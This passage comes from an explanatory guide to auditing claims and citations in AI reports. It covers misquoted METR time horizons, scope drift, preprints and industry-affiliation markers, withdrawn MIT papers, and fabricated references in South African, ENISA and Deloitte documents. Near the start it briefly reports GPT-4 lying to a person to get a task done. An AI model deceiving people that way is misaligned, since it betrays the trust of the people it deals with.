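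But the retellings make GPT-4 seem more independent than its evaluators found it to be. A reader of *Nexus* would think that GPT-4 could go to a website, find somebody and hire them on its own. According to the system card, the evaluators tested early versions of GPT-4 and judged them ineffective at acquiring resources and copying themselves without help. Hardly anyone repeats that conclusion, though it is in the same section as the TaskRabbit story.

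An auditor should therefore split the usual claim in two. One episode supports the claim that "GPT-4 lied to a person in pursuit of a goal", though it doesn't show how often this would happen. The claim that "GPT-4 hired a person by itself" is unsupported. Current AI agents can operate a browser and send messages unaided, so the second claim would be plausible about a 2026 model, but it would need a 2026 source.

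### Half an hour or five hours?

METR's time horizon measure is unusually easy to misquote. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI model try the same tasks. The model usually succeeds at the short ones and fails at the long ones. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a person needs, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

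The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. One can read off a length for any success rate, and the lengths differ enormously. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two of them for that model. They imply a k of about 0.58, which gives a third:

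| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes (calculated from the other two) |

The 90% figure is accurate only if the curve has the right shape, and METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks. All three lengths describe the same model and the same test results, but a company that wanted to impress investors could cite the top row and a sceptic could cite the bottom one.

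Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. These figures are almost certainly 80% horizons, the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. "Some" is apt, but "reliably" is generous for a system that fails one time in five.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took the other approach in July. Its executive summary cites a study in which the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. A chart in the body has a scale of up to four hours and a caption about tasks that an agent "can complete autonomously". Neither the summary nor the caption gives a success rate. Someone who read the Safety Report's half-hour figure and then saw the chart could easily conclude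 that AI had improved several times over in five months, when much of the difference comes from using a 50% success rate instead of the Safety Report's 80%.

The choice of threshold has little effect on the doubling rate, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, but it matters much more for the panel's forecast. The panel wrote that if the trend continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. If the horizons double every 4.6 months from Opus 4.5's level, the faster of the two rates on the panel's chart, the 50% horizon reaches a 40-hour working week in about 14 months and the 80% horizon in about 30 months. A government planning for the effect on jobs would want to know which threshold the panel meant.

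Other details besides the success rate also get lost, and most of the questions and answers on METR's page address misreadings. A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI can work alone, and the AI usually finishes much faster. Nor does it mean that the AI has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would be slower than an experienced member of staff.

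The figures also apply mainly to software tasks. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

A further problem with Coast FM's "twice as good" is that doubling the task length doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

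Critics also leave out qualifying conditions when they repeat numbers. The Decoder complained that METR's test "only covers 14 samples", but METR's page describes more than a hundred tasks. The 14 is probably the number of tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. The complaint would be reasonable if The Decoder had included that range.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus correctly pointed out that people alarmed by Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of around 16 hours had ignored both the 50% success threshold and the restriction to software. He also argued that nobody knows whether the trend will hold at 95% or 99% success. That is fair too, though the trend at 80% gives some reason to expect that it will.

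### When the source changes its own numbers

Sometimes a source revises a figure, but reports that cited it keep the old one. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March, it corrected a mistake in its statistical method. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave the same model's time horizon as 12 hours, presumably using the corrected estimate, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Two briefs could therefore cite METR accurately but give different numbers, and readers would have to check the dates to find out why.

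New tasks change the estimates too. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four, although the model had not changed. An auditor needs to record the version of the suite as well as the date, or the fall will look like number drift introduced by whoever cited the figure.

The current figures are from November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff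 found none of them useful.

The Safety Report's half-hour figure for what agents "can now" do is badly out of date, even when quoted accurately. Dividing 27 hours by half an hour to claim a 54-fold improvement would also be wrong. The nearest like-for-like comparison is with Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, which gives a five- to six-fold improvement, although the tasks changed between those two measurements.

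### From one company or model to "AI"

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, and published the results on 5 November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Within weeks the main finding existed in several versions:

- In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the pace of AI development at Anthropic, judged by scores on well-specified tests, is "very roughly" twice that of previous years, mostly because of help from AI.
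- In Newsroom America, AI "might be" speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two.
- In Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, new AI models are being developed about twice as fast as a year ago.

Mother Jones includes the most conditions. Newsroom America names the company and keeps the hedge, but attributes the whole doubling to AI. If AI accounts for only most of the extra speed, its own effect is less than a doubling. Omni says the data came from Anthropic, but extends the finding to new models in general and leaves out the tests. This is scope drift, and it matters because one company's progress could double while the rest of the industry continued at its previous pace.

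None of these journalists could check the finding properly, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, but a reader who sees only the number two doesn't learn this either.

Scope drift can also start in the researchers' own abstract, before anyone cites the work. *Frontier Lag* measures how often this happens. David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched a large index of academic papers for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model and reported a numerical result. A language model read each title and abstract and recorded whether the conclusion was about the model tested or about AI in general.

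An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts refer to "AI" as a class (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%), after correcting for the software's mistakes. In the study's invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without web search or extra reasoning, and write that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A journalist who repeats that sentence has copied it accurately, and an auditor who compares a report only with the abstract would pass it.

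*Frontier Lag* also compares the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. It scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is most of a major generation (about 12 points).

Few papers give the date of testing, though. It appears in only 18.4% of those whose full text could be searched. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, unless the model came out later than that. The answer depends heavily on this assumption:

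| Assumed date of testing, where the paper has none | Papers | Median gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier (main result) | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| No assumption, only papers with a stated date | 746 | 3.52 |

The gap is positive in every row, so the typical paper tested a model behind the best one. It is much less certain whether that model was most of a generation behind or less than a third of one. The papers with stated dates need no guesswork, but they may not be typical, since medical researchers give the date far more often than coding researchers do. Anyone who cites *Frontier Lag* for "academics test models a generation out of date" leaves out a condition that changes the size of the gap threefold.

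The study doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Nobody reran the experiments with better models, and a weakness found in an old model may persist in a new one. The study also doesn't show that every general statement about AI is unjustified, because a team that tests many models and finds the same failure in all of them has some reason to generalise. It can't explain why researchers chose the models they did. The reason could be cost, access or slow publication.

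It also does not support the popular suspicion that papers reach negative conclusions by testing worse models. Papers with negative conclusions had a gap 0.29 points smaller than those with positive ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

To catch this kind of drift, an auditor has to read the methods section, not just the abstract, and write down the model, its version, its settings and the date. Papers often don't report all of these. *Frontier Lag* could assess the reporting of settings in the full text of 3,052 papers, and 36 of them reported every setting that applied to their main model.

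## How much does it matter that a source is a preprint, a company report or a blog post?

It depends on the claim the source is cited for. A company's web page is good evidence that the company sells a product, but poor evidence that the product is safe. AI reports cite many documents that have not been through peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other specialists, called referees, to judge a paper before accepting it. This is a smaller weakness than most readers think, because referees check less than they imagine. It usually matters more whether anyone without a stake in the result has seen the evidence.

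### What peer review adds

A good referee will notice a missing control group, ask for details of the method, or insist on a more cautious conclusion. But referees rarely see the raw data, rerun the code or open the references. The medical studies that found about one in six citations to be wrong looked mostly at peer-reviewed journals.

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of those papers, and estimate that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the review process.

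A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without peer review. Two studies in biomedicine suggest that papers usually change little between the preprint and the journal:

- Brierley and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, found a definite change to the conclusions in 17.2% of abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2% of others. Most of the changes did not alter the main message.
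- Carneiro and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature*, used a checklist of details that a paper should report. The published versions had about 5 percentage points more of them than the preprints.

Both comparisons leave out preprints that no journal published, which are probably worse on average. There seems to be no similar study of AI safety papers.

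AI safety results often come out as preprints, system cards or blog posts, partly because journals are slow and partly because only the developer can run certain tests. Outsiders can't examine a model before its release unless the company lets them, so the system card may be the only record of those tests. Referees could judge only what the company chose to write down. Several company documents may also describe the same tests. Blog posts sometimes get a kind of peer review after publication. For example, commenters on 1a3orn's audit of the biological-risk citations found mistakes in it, and anybody can read the exchange.

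Writers can handle company evidence well by naming the company in the sentence. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that "security analyses by AI companies" indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. The executive summary states much the same thing as fact, without mentioning the companies. Neither passage has reference numbers, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell that companies supplied some of the evidence.

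### The asterisk and its edges

In the body of the Safety Report, readers can look for the asterisk that marks an industry-affiliated reference. The rule for awarding it changed between the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the 2026 edition:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Company publications | Reports that a for-profit AI company published | Papers that a for-profit AI company published |
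| Share of authors from such companies | At least 50% | More than half |
| Where the share of authors counts | Preprints | Papers of any kind |
| Caveat | Uses only the affiliations listed in the publication, and isn't exhaustive | None |

Unlike the 2025 rule, the 2026 rule gives no asterisk to a preprint with two company authors out of four, but does give one to a journal article written entirely by company staff.

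In practice, the 2026 team seems to have kept the old restriction to preprints. None of the journal articles or conference papers among the first 154 references has an asterisk, although several plainly qualify. They include the paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models (number 43), and OpenAI's paper on training models with human feedback (number 63). The 2025 edition cites "Siren's Song in the AI Ocean", a survey of AI hallucinations, as a preprint and gives it an asterisk (number 102). The 2026 edition cites it as a journal article, with the same 15 authors but no asterisk (number 140). The authors may have listed different employers in the journal version, but the asterisk was more likely dropped because the survey was no longer cited as a preprint.

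The 2025 edition has some apparent slips too. Numbers 40 and 42 are preprints by the same five people, mostly at Princeton University, but only number 42 has an asterisk. Number 36 also has one, although it comes from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit.

Neither rule covers a non-profit that takes money from an AI company. For instance, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test built by the non-profit Epoch AI. Reference 138 in the 2026 edition is Epoch's collection of benchmark results, which includes that test. It has no asterisk, which is correct under the rule. A professor who consults for an AI company but lists only a university wouldn't trigger an asterisk either.

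The asterisk is still useful, but it doesn't show whether the finding favors the company. An auditor should record who employed the authors, who paid for the work and who would benefit from the result, since these can be different parties.

### Counting source types

Nobody appears to have published a count of source types for the Safety Report or the UN panel's report. The table below sorts the first 100 of the 2026 Safety Report's 1,451 references by the publication type listed in each entry. It is only an illustration, and no second coder classified the references.

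| Kind of source | References | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 50 | 26 |
| Journal article, conference paper or academic book | 25 | 0 |
| Company report, system card or web page | 19 | 19 |
| Report or web page from a non-profit, university or government | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **45** |

Four entries name an organisation as the publisher but link to a preprint. The table counts them under the organisation, and counting them as preprints instead would raise the number of preprints to 54.

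This doesn't establish that only a quarter of the report's sources are peer-reviewed or that nearly half come from industry. The early references include those for a table of AI products, where a system card is a suitable source for confirming that a product exists. Of the first 50 references, 33 have an asterisk, compared with 12 of the next 50 and 13 of the 54 after that. The proportion could be different again in the rest of the list.

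Counting all 1,451 would solve that problem, but others would remain. Reference 76 is in the journal row because it appeared in *Nature*, but it is a news story, which referees don't review. Reference 57 is in the preprint row, though the same study later came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The report cites that version separately, as reference 104.

Two reports that rely on the same work can also look different because they cite different versions of it. RE-Bench is METR's test of how well AI agents carry out machine-learning research. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues cites the preprint (number 230), while the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the conference version (number 107). A program that counted peer-reviewed sources would include RE-Bench in the UN panel's total but not in the Safety Report's. An auditor can avoid this by recording both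 the version cited and the best version available when the report came out. The cited version still matters for checking the report's wording, because figures can change between versions.

### The materials-discovery paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described an experiment at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with an AI tool reportedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations than teams without it, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. *Nature* covered the paper. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

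In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the paper's research. MIT didn't explain what was wrong with the data, because student privacy law prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review. It asked arXiv, which hosts the preprint, to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so.

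Two MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had reported their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February. The Congressional Research Service report that Stanford lists is dated 27 March. Because the review was confidential, the report's writers had no way to know that the paper they cited was already under suspicion.

MIT correctly noted that preprints have not had peer review, but that may not be the main lesson. The author had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where referees would have seen a polished manuscript by somebody who claimed access to a company's private records. They might have asked for proof that the data were real, but peer review doesn't normally require it.

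The 2025 Safety Report's standards for sources might not have excluded the paper either, because a paper can meet them all and still depend on data that nobody else has examined. The UN's climate panel has formal rules for using unpublished sources. The Safety Report's writers instead promised to cite only "high-quality" work and listed six signs of it: an original contribution, good use of earlier research, fair discussion of objections, clear methods, stated limitations and influence among scientists.

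The materials paper is not among the first 149 references in the January 2025 Safety Report. The labour-market section, where it would fit best, draws on later references, so an auditor would have to search those before concluding that the report doesn't cite it. The writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024, and the paper appeared close to that date. MIT dates the arXiv posting to November, but the paper's arXiv number belongs to December. Both dates could be partly right if an earlier copy was already circulating elsewhere.

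### The ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) is a working paper with the subtitle "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors were at MIT, and two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

The exact figure was 80.83% of about 2,800 incidents. The authors attributed these attacks to criminals who use AI, which is a weaker claim than the subtitle, because a gang might use a chatbot to translate its ransom notes and still break into networks without AI. By September the trade press had made the claim stronger still. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI "powered" the attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

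In October, security researchers examined the paper's evidence. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, none of which mentioned AI. Critics also complained that the paper included malware that had been inactive for years and didn't explain how its authors had decided that AI was involved, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that one critic, Kevin Beaumont, dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense. MIT's business school then removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

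A citation-tracing audit would probably have caught the ransomware paper, because anybody could open the government advisories and search them for "AI". An auditor who traced a report's citation of the materials paper would have found a detailed first-hand account of an experiment, and would most likely have marked the claim as supported. The auditor could have noted only that the data were private and that nobody had confirmed them.

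Neither paper would have received an asterisk under the 2026 rule, because Toner-Rodgers was a university student writing alone and exactly half of the ransomware paper's authors worked for a company. The 2025 rule could have covered the ransomware paper, but only if the report's team treated a working paper as a preprint and a cybersecurity firm as an AI company.

Both papers also carried MIT's name, which probably made people less likely to look closely. Reports that cited them before the withdrawals will still cite them unless somebody corrects the reports. An auditor should check each source's current status and note the date of the check. If a source was withdrawn after a report came out, the report should be corrected, but the withdrawal doesn't show that its writers were careless.

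### Has anybody else checked the result?

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how often AI safety papers cite an outside check of their main result. The pilot covered ten papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on safety testing, two on the inner workings of models and one on robustness. Navaie gave each a yes or no on five points:

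| What the paper has | Papers out of ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case results, or results under attack | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Enough transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| A citation to independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |
| A real discussion of remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break the system, any of which would have counted as verification. Navaie argues that even the top of the interval, 27.8%, is low enough to show that the practice can't be common.

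That conclusion is a little strong for ten papers and one coder. The interval includes rates above one paper in four, which would make the practice fairly common, and it accounts only for chance in the choice of papers, not for coding mistakes or an unrepresentative sample. When a study finds none in n papers, the upper limit of this kind of interval is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). Navaie plans a full study with at least 30 papers and two coders. If it also finds none in 30, the upper limit will fall to about 11%, which would be much more convincing.

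A larger sample also won't fix the test's timing problem, which is that a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own result because other researchers usually repeat an experiment after reading about it. A score near zero might be normal in chemistry or psychology too, and the pilot has no comparison group. A more informative test would search for later work that tested the main claims of papers that are two or three years old. An auditor can do the same for the key claims in an AI report, where the search is worth the time.

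The outside check doesn't have to appear in a journal. The AI Security Institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview on its own website, and those tests supported Anthropic's general claims about the model more than a referee could have by reading the company's announcement.

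## What do references that do not exist reveal?

A fabricated reference is the easiest fault for an outsider to prove, and it shows that nobody checked the final reference list against the sources before publication. Since 2025, readers have found false references in a South African draft policy on AI, in reports by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and in a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. A fabricated reference doesn't show that the claim attached to it is false. How much it should lower trust in the rest of the document depends mostly on how it got there.

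### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. It proposed an AI Safety Institute, an ethics board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. News24 reporters went through the policy's 67 references and found at least six that were made up (*Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations*, 2026).

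They checked the references mostly by asking the journals. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* replied that it had never published the cited article, or anything by anyone called Burman, the supposed lead author. Editors at two other journals couldn't find the articles cited from their journals either. A fourth article wasn't in the issue of the *Journal of African Law* that the draft cited, and a fifth was attributed to an "AI Policy Journal" that doesn't seem to exist.

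The department first told News24 that these were "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. The minister, Solly Malatsi, then called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and withdrew the draft, in a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). He gave unverified AI-generated citations as the most plausible explanation. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, dates the withdrawal to 26 April, 16 days after the draft's publication. According to the Daily Maverick, Malatsi also promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality checks.

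The six entries identified as false are 9% of the 67, while DLA Piper reports that "at least 10%" of the academic sources were false. Both figures could be right, because some of the 67 entries aren't academic. Neither is a full count, since News24 couldn't establish exactly how many were false.

### ENISA's footnotes

Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany, became suspicious of two ENISA reports from late 2025 because some passages seemed inconclusive and many footnote links were dead. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes (5%) were wrong, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which took the figure from Der Spiegel.

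Links also die when somebody reorganises a website, but one of these had a clue that the page may never have existed. The address, supposedly for a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, included the name "APT29", but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. Dietrich complained that one click would have been enough to catch the problem.

ENISA accepted responsibility and told Der Spiegel that it had used AI only for "minor editorial revisions". It attributed the faulty links to accidental changes during that editing and insisted that the core content was still valid, according to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*. If the editing did break the links, some of the 26 references were not strictly fabricated, because they had cited real pages before the software altered the addresses.

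Readers can't easily tell the difference. The report with 492 footnotes appears to be *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), and most of its footnotes are web addresses with no title, author or date. If the address is wrong, readers have nothing else to search for. The corrected version still has 492 footnotes, so ENISA probably repaired or replaced the bad ones instead of deleting them. The report's change log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, which both read "References edited" and don't mention AI or which footnotes changed.

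### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a Deloitte review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who break the rules. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the review in August and didn't recognise some of the books it cited. Graell (2025) recounts in *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* that Rudge asked colleagues about the books attributed to them. Rudge then emailed the Australian Financial Review.

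According to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), Deloitte's report contained a dozen references to two non-existent works attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor. It also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judgment that has no such paragraphs.

The newspaper asked Deloitte about four sources on 22 August. In a letter to Australia's finance department on 2 September, later released under freedom-of-information law, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used AI tools just before delivery to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, the team gave the tool its source list and draft citations. Staff reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors. A full review after the newspaper's enquiry found more.

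The corrected report came out on 3 October. It kept 127 of the original 141 sources, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*. The new version disclosed the use of AI, but the passage that Tadros and Karp quote is about a tool that the employment department had approved for analysing the welfare system. It doesn't cover the formatting of citations, where Deloitte said in its letter that the problem occurred. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department had to replace the report again in February 2026 with further corrections.

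By Graell's figures, Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of its A$439,142 fee, or 22%. An iAfrica article about false citations in official documents reports a refund of "$290,000 out of the $440,000", which would be two-thirds. But $290,000 is roughly the price of the whole report in US dollars, as Fortune (2025) reported. The article gives the fee in US dollars as the refund, which is an example of number drift.

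### How a language model invents a reference

A language model writes by predicting which text is likely to come next. If a paper is famous, its reference appears many times in the model's training data, and the model can usually reproduce it. If the paper is obscure, or no paper fits the sentence, the most likely text still looks like a reference. It has authors who work on the subject, a title made of the usual words, and a journal that covers the subject. The model can predict all of this without checking that the parts belong to the same paper. A model with a search tool can look the paper up, but people don't always provide the tool or make the model use it.

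Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, examine an AI-generated reference to an article that doesn't exist. The reference credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session mental-health treatment in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider researches such treatments, and the other two have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, and the DOI starts the same way as the journal's real ones.

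In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references in total. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest had errors such as a wrong DOI, which leaves about 44% that were fully correct. GPT-4o is far behind today's models, so the rate may now be much lower, but GPT-4o was one of the models in the tool that Deloitte's team used.

False references can also enter a document that a person wrote. A tool asked to tidy a reference list may reword titles or change identifiers, which is roughly what Deloitte and ENISA described. An author can also copy a false entry from a database. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that Google Scholar listed a non-existent 2024 conference paper on "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and that real papers cite it. A fabricated reference therefore doesn't prove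 that AI wrote the text around it, or even that the author used AI.

### Checking whether a source exists

An auditor has three main ways to check, and each has a catch:

- **Identifiers.** Open the DOI or link and compare the title there with the one in the reference. A working link isn't enough, because Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent article whose link led to a real paper on something else.
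- **Journal contents.** Look up the volume, issue and pages on the publisher's own site, or ask the editor. This is usually the strongest evidence for an article, but it doesn't help with books and reports.
- **Named authors.** Look at their publication lists or write to them. This works for books too, though authors may not reply.

A web search is a useful shortcut, but the only hits may be other documents with the same false reference. Finding nothing doesn't prove that a reference is false, either. When *Nature*'s reporters checked 100 suspicious publications by hand, they couldn't reach a conclusion about 13 of them, partly because some references were to regional journals in other languages.

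The codebook also needs a rule for telling fabricated references from careless ones. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find the work, or if they found a similar work but at least two of the reference's details, such as the title and the authors, matched no reliable source. Without such a rule, a strict auditor could count a reference with a misspelt name as fabricated.

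### How common are they?

Naddaf and Quill report that the share of computer-science papers with at least one potentially fabricated reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. These figures come from a study by Sakai and colleagues, though they could easily be misattributed to *Nature*, which did a separate analysis.

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted about 740,000 references, selected those that appeared to cite papers from these conferences or arXiv preprints, and searched databases for the titles. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each. They found fabrications in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They cleared the other nine in ten flagged papers, so publishing the software's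 output unchecked would have wrongly accused many people.

| Analysis | Publications | Share with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers at language-technology conferences | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill, with the company Grounded AI | More than 4,000 from five large publishers | About 1.6% in 2025 |
| Topaz's group at Columbia University | Biomedical papers in PubMed | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

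The PubMed row converts figures from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). For *Nature*'s analysis, Grounded AI's software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and the reporters confirmed a false reference in 65 of the top 100. They didn't check the rest by hand, so the 1.6% figure is probably too low. The other two studies show a rise too steep to blame on ordinary carelessness. *Nature*'s analysis covers only one year, so it can't show a rise.

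All these figures are shares of papers, so they can't be compared with the 9% for South Africa's draft, which is a share of references. A paper counts as affected even if only one of its 40 references is false. The rate for AI safety papers may be above average. At the latest conference Sakai and colleagues studied, "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" was among the subject areas with higher proportions of affected papers, though the numbers in each area were small.

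### What an existence check misses

Checking that cited papers exist won't catch real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. In medicine, about one citation in twelve doesn't support its claim at all. Rudge's suspicions about the Deloitte report began partly with this kind of error. According to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*, he noticed that the report used colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work. A program that looked up titles could have found the report's invented books, but only somebody who knew the scholars' work would have noticed this misuse.

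Correcting a nonexistent reference can make an unsupported claim harder to detect. Suppose an agency replaces the reference with a real paper on the same subject. The new reference passes every existence check, but nobody used that paper when writing the sentence, and the paper may not support the claim. An auditor should therefore keep the first version of a report and compare it with the corrected one.

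### Do a few false references discredit the rest?

Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24 with its check, expected doubts to spread to "the credibility of the entire document". Deloitte, by contrast, maintained in a correction note in its revised report that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations (quoted in Willison, 2025). ENISA defended its core content similarly. None of the three bodies appears to have published a check of its remaining citations that would resolve this disagreement.

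Fourie is right that false references are evidence about the others. The same people usually prepared the whole list, and if they didn't look up these sources, they may not have looked up others. But the strength of that evidence depends on what caused the errors. If a model drafted a passage and its references together, there may never have been any evidence behind the claim. If a tool damaged the references at the end, the writers may have read every source carefully. Rudge argued that nobody could trust Deloitte's recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis. That may be a good reason for distrust, but it is separate from the false citations, which Deloitte says came from the formatting.

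The body that published a report can often show whether AI editing corrupted a real reference by producing the draft from before the editing. If ENISA's explanation is correct, its earlier draft should have 26 working links where the published report had bad ones. Deloitte should likewise be able to show which real works its team had listed where the published report cited non-existent works by Crawford. A body that can't name the original source probably never had one.

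Checking whether every reference exists is cheap enough to do in full, at least for a list of 67. Checking whether the sources support the claims takes much longer, so a follow-up has to choose:

1. Every claim that had a false reference, including those whose reference the publisher has since deleted or replaced. The auditor should look for other evidence and note whether the wording changed.
2. The key claims, even if their references look fine. ENISA's summary, for example, has AI-supported phishing at more than 80% of social engineering worldwide, a figure that readers are likely to repeat.
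3. A random sample of claims from the sections with false references, and another from the sections without any.

The comparison in the third step shows whether the problems are confined to part of the document. The Daily Maverick reported problems in three of the six "pillars" of South Africa's draft policy. Suppose an auditor checked 20 claims from those three pillars and 20 from the others, and found that eight failed in the first group and one in the second. A gap that large would be hard to explain by chance, and it would suggest redoing three pillars and keeping the rest. If about eight failed in each group, the false references would reflect a problem with how the department wrote the whole document.

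## How should claims be sampled and coded?

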